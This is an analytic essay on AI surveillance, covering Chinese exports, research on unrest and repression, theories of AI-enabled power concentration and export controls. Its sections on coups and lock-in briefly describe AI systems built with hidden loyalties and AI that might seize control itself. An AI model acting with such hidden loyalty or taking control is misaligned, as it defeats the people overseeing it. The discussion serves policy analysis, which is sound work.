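Weak democracies and autocracies are also more likely to sign a deal with a Chinese firm in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest is associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the chance of a deal that year. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level. When Beraja and colleagues allow for each country's own trend, it grows to between 9 and 10 points and becomes significant at the 5% level. They find no such rise in mature democracies, in deals with American firms or in China's other advanced exports.

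This resembles their finding that Chinese police buy more facial recognition after local unrest, but the evidence is weaker. These data are annual, not quarterly like the Chinese data, so a contract signed in March and a protest in November fall in the same period. The economists also have no instrument like the weather to separate the effect of unrest from that of other changes in the same year. Their measure of unrest is very broad, covering investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

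In countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, elections got worse on an index of how fair and peaceful they are. The economists suggest that governments seeking more control do several things at once, such as harassing the opposition and buying cameras, and they don't conclude that the imports caused the decline. Two of their other results support this explanation: imports of Chinese weapons rose in the same years, and elections also got worse where governments bought surveillance AI from the United States, although that estimate is less precise.

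### Do Safe City systems reduce crime?

Huawei sells surveillance to cities under the name "Safe City". A package can include cameras, facial and number plate recognition, social media monitoring and a command centre. CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a 2019 brief from a US think tank, counted 73 agreements in 52 countries. Researchers cited by Carter and Carter report 700 cities in more than 100 countries for the same year, so people disagree about what counts as a Safe City.

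Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its system covered. CSIS checked this against Kenyan police reports, which show a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation.

According to BloombergQuint's *Huawei’s Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype*, Huawei replied that before-and-after comparisons can mislead because its systems make police better at analysing crime. This is reasonable, since police who record more crimes will seem to face more crime. But the objection applies equally to Huawei's own figure of 46%. A better test would compare cities that got the system early with similar cities that got it later.

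Some systems barely worked. In 2012 Kenya hired another Chinese company, Nanjing Les, to install cameras in central Nairobi for about $3.8 million. According to DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), Kenya's auditor-general found that senior staff sent to China for training spent the visit inspecting equipment, that the police could not run the control room, whose manual was in Chinese, and that most of the cameras failed within months. Kenya then turned to Huawei for a larger system with 1,800 high-definition cameras.

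Ecuador had too few police officers to monitor its cameras. Its national network, ECU-911, uses Chinese equipment and began operating in 2011. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that about 30 officers per shift were checking footage from 800 cameras in Quito. Footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of pursuing the government's opponents. A system that does little about street crime can therefore still be useful against a few known opponents.

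The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, studied 11 African countries and found no compelling evidence that smart city surveillance systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of them. The governments had spent at least $2 billion on the systems, mostly on Chinese products, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). The true total is higher, because there were no figures for two countries and the figures for the others were incomplete.

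CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, an interview with one of the study's editors, says the installations took place over five to ten years. Spending therefore averaged roughly $200 million to $400 million a year, including hardware. Chinese cities may have spent as much as $1.65 billion on computer vision software alone in 2020, so sales to these 11 countries have probably done little to fund innovation in China.

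### Do they increase repression?

Carter and Carter provide the best evidence on what happens after delivery. Their method, generalised synthetic control, estimates how much repression a country would have had without Huawei's equipment:

1. They identify trends in repression shared by countries that received nothing from Huawei.
2. They measure how closely each recipient followed those trends before its project began.
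3. They project the recipient's path forward and subtract it from what actually happened.

If a country's censorship score was projected to rise from 4 to 5 but rose to 7, the estimated effect would be 2.

In autocracies, Huawei projects increased internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring, each by 20% to 25% of the average difference between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of the corresponding difference. The projects had no consistent effect in democracies. Other forms of Chinese support, such as aid and weapons, had no similar effect in autocracies, so Huawei's equipment probably contributed to these increases.

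However, a government may buy the equipment because it has already decided to censor the internet. Carter and Carter control for protests, coups and economic conditions, but they cannot observe a government's plans. Their measures of repression also rely on experts' judgements. They get similar results with Freedom House's ratings of internet freedom, but those are judgements too.

All four outcomes concern the internet, and communications made up about 90% of the projects' value. The study is therefore better evidence about network equipment than about facial recognition. No comparable study has followed countries before and after they installed smart cameras.

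Most of what is known about cameras comes from individual cases. In the CIVICUS interview, Wairagala Wakabi says that Uganda and Zimbabwe use facial recognition to identify activists and protesters, even after protests have ended. IPS's summary of the same research says only that government critics in Zimbabwe fear the technology is used to target them, which isn't evidence that the police can identify them.

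Democratic institutions can limit state surveillance in countries that import the technology. Costa Rica was one of the largest recipients of Huawei projects in Carter and Carter's data. After its president set up a unit that compiled confidential personal data, prosecutors raided his offices in 2020 and he disbanded the unit. In Serbia, Huawei supplied cameras for Belgrade, but in 2021 and again in 2022 the government withdrew draft laws that would have allowed live facial recognition, after campaigners objected.

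### Do governments stay in power longer?

Beraja and colleagues compared 44 weak democracies and autocracies by how much Chinese surveillance AI they imported during unrest. One of the 21 that imported more than the median amount became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If the technology made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. The groups may also have differed from the start, since governments determined to stay in power have more reason to buy the technology.

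The evidence differs from country to country. In Uganda, police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, the main opposition leader, in 2018. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei engineers helped them intercept his encrypted messages, but Huawei denied this. In 2019 the security forces bought a $126 million facial recognition system from Huawei, and President Yoweri Museveni won the 2021 election. But Museveni had been in power since 1986, and his security forces killed dozens of people during protests before the vote, so he may not have needed the cameras to win.

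Zambia's government reportedly got similar help from Huawei engineers to track down journalists and intercept their messages. President Edward Lungu still lost the 2021 election and left office. Ecuador elected an opposition candidate the same year, and Belgrade's cameras did not prevent the mass protests that led Serbia's prime minister to resign in January 2025. Imported surveillance doesn't guarantee that a government survives, although these governments might have fallen sooner without it.

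### Is China spreading its model, or are buyers choosing it?

American officials often describe these exports as part of a Chinese plan to spread authoritarian rule. The main alternative explanation is that local demand drives adoption. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, finds some support for both: countries that matter strategically to China are more likely to adopt its surveillance platforms, and so are countries with high crime rates. CSIS found that a country's income predicted adoption of Safe City products about as well as its freedom rating did.

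Kenya shows how supply and demand can work together. In 2013, gunmen from the militant group al-Shabaab killed 67 people at the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi, and the government wanted a visible response. *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* (Jili, 2026) recounts that Huawei could offer cameras, installation, training and maintenance in one package, with a cheap loan from a Chinese state bank. Kenya had a reason to buy a surveillance system after the attack, and the loan encouraged it to buy a Chinese one quickly, with less competition and scrutiny.

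The South African research institute SAIIA (2020) found that more Chinese finance for communications had not made African recipients more authoritarian or led them to adopt a Chinese model of the internet. This finding counts against the strongest version of the claim that China exports its political system, but it is compatible with Carter and Carter's results if Huawei gave existing autocracies better tools without turning democracies into autocracies.

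Local demand can still be for repression, as when a president wants to track the opposition. Jili also warns that governments may buy a system for legitimate reasons and then use it to monitor protests. China can therefore strengthen autocracies by selling to any willing buyer, even if it doesn't intend to spread its model.

### What other countries sell

Governments that want surveillance AI have many suppliers. Germany had the second most smart city deals, with 124 to China's 158. Beraja and colleagues' data also include an American company's sale to Kuwait and an Israeli system that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. Israel has a small home market, so strong exports don't always depend on large demand at home. Israel's NSO Group became known for Pegasus, spyware that takes over phones and has been found on the phones of journalists and activists in many countries.

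Russia's NtechLab, which supplied facial recognition to Moscow, also sold it to an Indian railway operator for use in stations. European companies have sold surveillance technology to China. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that Morpho, a French company that later became part of Idemia, won a 2015 contract to supply facial recognition to Shanghai's police. So some of the Chinese police demand that was supposed to build up a domestic industry went to a foreign competitor.

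## How could AI surveillance help concentrate power?

Power becomes concentrated when a small group gains control over a society and others can no longer check it. Preventing protests is only a small part of this, because protesters rarely remove dictators on their own. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as army officers and ministers removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy.

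Writers who worry that AI could concentrate power disagree about who would end up in control, so they also describe different targets for surveillance. These range from ordinary citizens to the officials and soldiers whose cooperation every ruler has needed so far.

### Could a dictatorship last indefinitely?

The economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 chapter *The totalitarian threat* is about governments that tried to control every part of life, such as those of Stalin, Mao and Hitler. They killed more than 100 million civilians, but Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to keep power and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A regime that wanted only to survive could be much less violent.

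Caplan thinks totalitarian rule usually ends because of succession. In extracts from the chapter, published as *What the Future Holds*, he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China moved towards a market economy after Mao. Future leaders lose faith in the system when they see freer and richer countries. A regime could cut them off from the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so Caplan fears any move towards one, along with any technology that makes succession easier. Surveillance might make it easier if it helped an ageing leader find out which possible successors really agreed with him.

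Writing for Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.5% per century. He called the number a guess, and he made it long before today's AI.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could make a regime permanent. They argue that it could, in four steps:

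1. AGI systems store the regime's goals exactly, with copies in many places, so the goals survive the death of any leader.
2. AGI systems do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so no human supporter can stage a coup or stand aside while someone else does.
3. AGI systems outnumber people and can watch anyone who might become a threat.
4. The regime already dominates the world, so no foreign power can intervene.

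They are less sure than Caplan that succession matters so much. They cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would rule for only about four more years if people did not age. That fits Svolik's count, in which most leaders fell to rivals. Both findings could be true if coups end most dictatorships while succession changes the few secure enough to avoid them.

To show that surveillance on this scale is affordable, Finnveden and colleagues imagine giving every person an AI watcher. Renting computers roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $87,600 a year. Doing this for each of China's 1.4 billion people would cost about $123 trillion a year, more than the world produced in 2022. But the price of computing has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. A sixfold fall would cut the annual cost to about $20 trillion, roughly the size of China's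 economy today, and a 300-fold fall would cut it to about $0.4 trillion.

Watching only the people who could organise a coup would be far cheaper than watching everyone. No AI could have done this work in 2022, but at that year's price, computers for 100,000 AI watchers, one for each senior official and officer, would cost about $8.8 billion a year, which a large state could afford. High costs may therefore protect ordinary citizens for longer than they protect a ruler's rivals.

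Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime could manage with much less surveillance, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army. It could even tolerate criticism, since critics couldn't threaten it. The same methods could protect a democracy by preventing a revolution while letting people change the government by voting.

They argue only that such a regime is feasible, not that it is likely. They also assume that engineers can make AGI systems reliably pursue their assigned goals. Otherwise, the systems might take control themselves. In this account, surveillance protects power that a person or group already has, but they don't explain how that power was gained.

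### Coups that need few people

A coup has always needed many people, because soldiers have to obey the plotters and officials have to keep the government running. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar suggested in 2025 that if AI systems can do that work, a small group can seize power with far fewer allies.

They describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could give military and government jobs to AI systems that obey him instead of the law. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later installs. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan the coup, break into computers and design weapons.

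Surveillance is not essential to any of these plans, but it could help with all of them. Before the coup, a president could find out which officers were likely to resist and transfer them. Afterwards, he could arrest people before they could organise a general strike. Facial recognition would help more with preventing the strike than with identifying the officers, because a camera can show that two generals had dinner together but not what they said. Finding that out requires access to their conversations or messages, and software that can analyse language.

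The plotters would also take a serious risk, because with so few people involved, an AI system with its own aims would be hard to notice or stop. A cautious plotter might want human allies as a safeguard, and those allies could still refuse or betray him. No army yet relies on AI for most of its force, so the account is mainly a warning about what governments should avoid building.

### Governments that need their citizens less

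*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that doesn't require anyone to plot to take power. Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and everyday cooperation, which has given them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI eventually produces most of the tax revenue and does most of the work of government, those reasons disappear. Elections may continue, but politicians face weaker consequences for ignoring voters.

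Citizens could normally still protest, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on officials. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders and whose families may suffer from a harsh policy. So far there is only weak evidence of such replacement. Chinese police forces hired slightly fewer people after buying more AI.

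Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with today's rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their people. A government that no longer needs taxes from its citizens may be freer to ignore them. The comparison has limits, though, because well-established courts, parties and elections can still restrain such a government. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

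*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will improve without interruption. An interruption would greatly weaken the argument about taxes and soldiers, because today's AI cannot replace most workers or armies. It would weaken the argument about surveillance less, because the police can already use software to identify people.

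### Amodei's warning about autocracy

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei argues that autocrats today can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and that AI would remove that limit. He expects rulers to use AI for autonomous weapons, propaganda and strategic advice as well as surveillance.

He has in mind a powerful AI that could break into almost any computer, read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. It could then find groups of disloyal people as they form and break them up before they grow.

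False alarms would be less of a problem for such a list than for a search for future rebels, because disagreement is more common than rebellion. Suppose 300,000 people in a city of one million dislike the government, and the system judges 99% of people correctly. It would flag 297,000 critics and 7,000 others, so about 98% of the names would be right. But no government can arrest 300,000 people in one city. The list would be more useful for deciding who gets a promotion, a passport or a place at university, which officials can deny without force.

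Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger because it combines strong AI, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. He lists democracies with advanced AI next, followed by autocracies that merely host large data centres, and then AI companies like his own. He argues that even if rival powers kept each other from conquering other countries, each government could still use AI against its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves.

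Amodei's critics mostly object to his role in the AI industry. According to UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*, he treats the commercial race to build AI as a force of nature, although leaders like him chose to join it. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's model Claude reaches government customers through Palantir, whose software US immigration officers use to find migrants. It accepts that this does not clearly break Amodei's rules, but argues that his products could strengthen autocracy at home while he tries to defend democracy abroad. These criticisms are good reasons to scrutinise his proposals, especially those that would help his company, but they don't show that his account of how surveillance could work is wrong.

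### What police purchases add

In all of these accounts, somebody has to build and pay for a great deal of surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues name some general incentives to do so, such as competition between states and the wish for efficient government. Research on the loop adds a more specific incentive, with data showing that police forces buy facial recognition after local unrest.

Suppose workers in one Chinese city protest about unpaid wages, and the police buy facial recognition. A year later, the police in a neighbouring city buy the same system after a dispute over land. Neither force wants to help anyone seize power, but a future leader who did want to seize it would already have much of the equipment and staff who know how to use it. The main task left would be to connect the cities' systems.

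Something similar has happened in the United States, where the motive was fighting crime rather than unrest. Many towns bought number plate cameras from a company called Flock to find stolen cars and solve other crimes, but they also unintentionally built a tool for national enforcement. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had made more than 4,000 searches of these camera networks for federal officers or with an apparent link to immigration.

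Crime, traffic and national programmes probably explain most Chinese purchases too, since local unrest accounts for few of them. The loop is therefore one of several ways a state can build a surveillance system without planning to seize power. The other half of the loop, in which police purchases improve the technology, matters less here because a leader can also use AI developed for banks, shops or office workers, as Chinese police already do with free language models.

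The research on the loop does not show that these systems concentrate power. It covers local protests and one technology in a country where a single party had already ruled for more than 60 years. The clearest sign of power concentration in China during the study period was the removal of the presidential term limit in March 2018, which the national legislature approved by 2,958 votes to 2. Street cameras had little to do with this change, which was possible because the Party controlled the legislature.

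The studies also don't cover coups or contests between leaders. A system that prevents wage protests might not stop a general from seizing power, and it might help him if he controlled it. The studies don't cover AI that can reason about what people say either, and most of the warnings depend on that ability. The research therefore makes it more plausible that governments will build the equipment, but it provides very little evidence about the later steps.

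### Does surveillance strengthen the centre or the local police?

Most of the contracts in the Chinese studies come from local and provincial agencies. If a city's police control the footage, surveillance first strengthens the city's own officials, who can use it to stop residents from complaining to Beijing about them.

The central government can gain power if it gets direct access to the data, or if it uses AI to watch officials. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 on a system called Zero Trust, which searched government databases for signs of corruption, such as unusual property transfers. It had caught 8,721 officials since 2012 in a trial covering about 30 counties and cities. But some local governments had stopped using it, and officials who run a surveillance system can often switch it off when it is used to monitor them.

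A central surveillance system also endangers the ruler, because whoever runs it learns a lot about everyone else at the top. Zhou Yongkang controlled China's police and domestic security until 2012. In 2015 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets. A leader who fears such a rival has reason to split surveillance among several agencies that watch each other, even if this makes each one less effective. Reliable AI could remove this trade-off by doing the work of the security chief's staff and reporting only to the leader. This is why Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems loyal to one person.

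Central control does not always increase the risk of abuse. In a democracy, a national court or data protection authority may restrain a local police force that would otherwise ignore the rules. The risk grows when the central government gains access to local data and no independent body can see what it does with the data.

### Do suppliers gain power over the state?

Surveillance systems can give a supplier power over a government that cannot quickly replace them. EA Crux Project quotes the Carnegie Endowment's view that systems from different companies don't work together and that switching is expensive, so countries that rely on Chinese surveillance tools will probably keep buying them for now. A small country with one foreign supplier may have to accept higher prices, and it may worry that the supplier's government can see its data.

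In China, the state is in a stronger position than the firms that supply its surveillance technology. SenseTime and Hikvision look more like instruments of the state than rivals to it. Cities could choose from many suppliers of AI software, and when they paid SenseTime late, it could do little except drop them as customers. Hikvision is much larger, but its controlling shareholder belongs to a state-owned electronics group.

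The most advanced AI models could be different, because only a few companies can build them. If a government runs its intelligence analysis on one company's model and needs two years to replace it, the company can make demands during that time. But the company can use this leverage only if it can survive the government's response, which can include threats like those Anthropic faced when it refused to drop its limits on the military use of Claude.

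A company could also exploit a government's dependence on its AI models by building a hidden loyalty into them. It might never threaten to withdraw the models, since it would gain more from their continued use. The government could reduce this risk by testing the models and using several suppliers for the same task.

In his later 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei concludes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of very capable AI. He compares the danger from companies to that of the East India Company, a British trading firm that came to rule much of India. The most worrying case may be a close alliance between a government and a company. If the government protects the company from competitors and the company gives the government whatever it asks for, neither has much reason to check the other.

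### Reasons to expect less danger

Governments also use surveillance for ordinary purposes. London's police use live facial recognition to arrest suspects, and a city may use its street cameras to clear traffic accidents. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run states to offer real benefits, including less crime and less petty corruption. A ban would give up these benefits. But they also make it easier to build a system that a later government could abuse, because voters who want safer streets will support it.

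Governments may also overestimate how well their surveillance systems work, because suppliers exaggerate and local officials have reason to report success. A ruler who trusts a faulty system may miss a plot or an uprising, so surveillance could occasionally bring a regime down faster. The system would still have harmed the people it wrongly identified. Such failures become less likely as the technology improves.

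Technology can also protect people from surveillance. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the police cannot read it on the network. It doesn't help if they have broken into the phone, and it doesn't hide faces from cameras. People can also use AI to find and fix the flaws that spies exploit. Amodei doubts that such defences will work unless the defenders have AI as powerful as the attackers'. Free models that anyone can download should help the defenders, because they are only a few months behind the best ones. But a state has more computers than its critics and controls the cameras.

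Laws may also adapt. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone location records from a phone company. The court recognised that cheap, complete tracking differs from having an officer follow a suspect. But agencies can still buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. Amodei thinks the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation in public places. That mattered little when there would have been too many recordings for people to listen to, but AI could transcribe them all and work out who was loyal.

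Amodei proposes that Congress stop agencies from buying such data for mass analysis and ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He also wants anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. These rules would help as long as judges and legislators remained independent, but much less if the government could use surveillance to find something embarrassing about each of them.

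### What should raise or lower concern?

Watching what happens to the people who can still refuse an order or remove a leader is a more useful guide to these dangers than counting cameras, because a country can have many cameras and strong courts. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the security forces' work AI does and whether democratic procedures still affect what governments do.

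Several developments would be reasons for more concern:

- A government uses AI to monitor judges, legislators, journalists or its own officers for loyalty, and those it flags lose their jobs.
- Police and soldiers become fewer while the government's ability to use force grows.
- Penalties follow automatically from surveillance, as with Iran's headscarf fines, and people have no realistic way to appeal.
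- One office gains access to data from many agencies and keeps no record that outsiders can inspect.
- A government defeats a mass uprising mainly by finding its organisers early, without having to rely on soldiers who are willing to shoot.

Concern would be lower if there were evidence that insiders can still act against their leaders, such as a coup or an open split among leaders in a country with advanced surveillance, or officers who refuse an unlawful order and keep their posts. Elections like Zambia's in 2021, when a president who had reportedly spied on his critics lost and left office, would also lower concern. In democracies, it would be reassuring if courts made agencies delete illegally collected data, and if cities could refuse to share footage with the national government without losing money or facing prosecution.

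## Can export controls weaken the loop?

Chinese surveillance firms have lost some American suppliers and investors because of export controls, but Chinese police can still get good facial recognition. The strictest controls cover the most advanced AI chips, and a large city probably needs only a few hundred of those to match the faces its cameras film.

### Three aims

An export control is a legal restriction on selling specified goods, software or technology to foreign buyers or for specified uses. Governments have used such controls, along with limits on investment, to pursue three different aims:

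- keeping equipment from China's security agencies and the firms that supply them
- slowing a rival's progress in general AI capabilities
- stopping their own companies from selling surveillance tools to abusive governments anywhere

An export control can achieve one aim without advancing the others. If a chip ban delayed China's best language model by a year, police cameras would still work as before.

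| Measure | What it restricts | What it could weaken | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | US products for named police bodies and surveillance firms | Firms' ability to build systems and supply the police | In force |
| US investment bans | US money for surveillance and AI firms | Firms' research budgets | In force |
| US chip controls | Advanced AI chips and large-scale rental of them | Mainly general AI capabilities | In force, but looser for some chips |
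| US proposal of July 2024 | Facial recognition for mass surveillance, and sales to foreign security agencies | Police access to new tools | Apparently never adopted |
| EU cyber-surveillance rules | Tools for covert surveillance | Repression in importing countries | In force |

### The Xinjiang listings

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which means they need a licence to receive controlled US items. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), 20 of them were public bodies in Xinjiang: the regional police headquarters, 18 local police bureaus and a police college. The department accused all 28 of involvement in human rights abuses against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

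The other eight were companies, including Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, the camera maker Dahua and the voice recognition developer iFlytek. The remaining two were Meiya Pico, which specialises in forensic data analysis, and Yixin, which works in nanotechnology, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. The US did not list CloudWalk until 2020.

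The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the department had listed companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve controlled US items. An American company now needs a licence to sell these organisations anything that US export rules cover, even an ordinary server. The department normally refuses these licences, with exceptions for items such as equipment that protects against chemical weapons.

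The listing did not name Chinese police outside Xinjiang, so they faced much looser rules. US export rules also do not cover software that anyone can download, so the listed firms could keep using free American tools for building neural networks.

Another gap is that a listing may not cover a company's whole group. SenseTime told investors that the listing applied only to its Beijing subsidiary. In September 2025 the department extended listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but two months later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Whether the rule applies now depends on whether Washington renewed the suspension.

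Governments can also use listings as bargaining chips. In 2020 the US listed a forensic institute run by China's Ministry of Public Security. It took the institute off the list in November 2023, when China agreed to help fight the fentanyl trade.

### Cutting off American investors

Investors, not cities, paid for most of SenseTime's research, so a ban on investment could in principle hurt such a firm more than a ban on selling it parts. A US order of November 2020 barred Americans from buying Hikvision shares. In June 2021 the US widened the grounds for such bans to include surveillance technology.

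On 10 December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from buying shares in SenseTime, which was about to list in Hong Kong. It extended the ban to Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk within a week. SenseTime postponed its listing but completed it before the end of the month, raising about US$740 million. Most of this came from Chinese investors, several of them state-backed, so the ban replaced American money with Chinese money. SenseTime had also raised several billion dollars before the ban.

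A broader rule took effect in January 2025. It bans new American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI for mass surveillance, whether or not the Treasury has named them, so it can cover start-ups before they grow. Chinese state funds could still replace the American money.

### The chip controls

In October 2022 the US restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The aim was to limit the computing power Chinese companies could use for leading AI models, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

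Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, designed slightly weaker versions for China. The US changed its technical limits in October 2023 to cover them. It also began to require licences for sales to Chinese companies' offices and data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May.

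The Trump administration has since loosened some controls and tightened others. In 2025 it restricted the H20, another chip Nvidia had made for China, then let Nvidia sell it in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 it moved a much stronger chip, the H200, from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions an exporter must meet to qualify for that review. Shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number sold for use in the US, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Buyers must also stop organisations on US restricted lists from using the chips remotely. A cloud company could therefore buy H200s but could not rent them to a listed firm such as Hikvision.

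The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Few seem to have arrived. A department official told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and Nvidia says it has stopped sending H200s to China.

Some Chinese companies get chips by other routes. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access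 to American AI* (2026).

Renting was mostly legal until 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China. Data centres that already do so have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

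The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among its examples of threats. A Chinese police force could use the same chips to watch residents, but these controls aim mainly at military power and the race to build better AI.

### Controls on surveillance tools

After the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, the US limited sales to China of police equipment such as restraints and helmets. Those rules barely covered the servers and software required for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *American companies fed China's growing surveillance network, report shows*.

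In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed controls that would have targeted the loop much more directly. They covered facial recognition technology, sales to foreign security agencies, and Americans' support for those agencies. The facial recognition controls would have applied to systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024).

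A control based on a product's design would cover a complete system for scanning crowds, but it could miss a matching algorithm that a firm sells for office doors and a police force later connects to street cameras. The proposed control on security agencies would have helped close that gap because it depended on the buyer as well as the product.

The last known official step on the proposal is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* notice, which extended the public comment period. Biometric Update reported that campaigners were still calling for licence requirements on sales to high-risk security agencies in late 2025, so the proposal had evidently not taken effect by then, and there is no sign that it has since.

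The European Union has had rules on cyber-surveillance exports since September 2021. Companies need a licence to export certain listed tools, such as equipment for intercepting phone calls. National authorities can also demand a licence for an unlisted tool if a buyer might use it for internal repression or serious human rights abuses. An exporter who discovers such a risk must report it.

The EU's definition covers tools specially designed for covert surveillance using data from information and telecommunications systems. This describes spyware well but fits street cameras poorly, because people can see them. Under European Commission guidance from October 2024, facial recognition can meet the definition in some circumstances, such as when it analyses stored video, but exporters and national authorities have to judge each case.

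### What American companies sold to Chinese police

Chinese police also used foreign technology to build their systems. An Associated Press investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), reported that American companies had sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, other government bodies and surveillance firms over about 25 years. It drew on leaked files, procurement records and more than 100 interviews. IBM and others said they had followed the law.

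Much of this was general-purpose equipment. Xinjiang's police systems used databases from Oracle and Microsoft and cloud software from VMware. Engineers told Kang that the authorities preferred Chinese hardware but found the foreign software irreplaceable, partly because their systems already ran on American products.

A supplier can become unnecessary once a customer copies its product. IBM licensed a Chinese company, Landasoft, to sell i2, a program that helps police find connections between people. IBM says it ended the relationship in 2014. Leaked emails show that Landasoft then copied i2 to build the software behind the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang's system for flagging people to investigate or detain. An export ban after 2014 could have denied Landasoft updates, but not what it had already copied.

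Sales slowed from 2019 but did not end. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies until the US imposed sanctions, and Chinese police still buy systems that contain both companies' chips. Dell and VMware sold products in Tibet and Xinjiang to police, or to organizations that supplied police with data, as late as 2022, according to the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation into how US tech firms enabled China's* (2025). Dell said it checks carefully that it complies with export rules.

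### What happened to the listed firms

The table gives four listed companies' revenue from their annual reports, in billions of RMB.

| Company | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 | Change, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | 57.7 | 81.4 | 92.5 | +60% |
| Dahua | 26.1 | 32.8 | 32.2 | +23% |
| iFlytek | 10.1 | 18.3 | 23.3 | +131% |
| SenseTime | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 | +25% |

None of the companies on the list collapsed, but they might have grown faster if they hadn't been listed. Hikvision's revenue grew by about 27% a year in the five years before 2019 and about 10% a year in the five years after. The listing may explain part of the slowdown, but the pandemic, China's property slump, cities' shortage of money and the difficulty of growing fast as a very large company may also have contributed.

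Research also continued. Hikvision roughly doubled its annual research spending between 2019 and 2025. CloudWalk, Megvii and SenseTime were still among the leaders in US government accuracy tests in 2024, at least four years after their listings.

Some research ties ended. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed its joint project with SenseTime after the listing (WorldECR, 2019), and in 2020 it ended a partnership with iFlytek. But researchers publish most new methods openly, so a firm without an American partner can still read about them.

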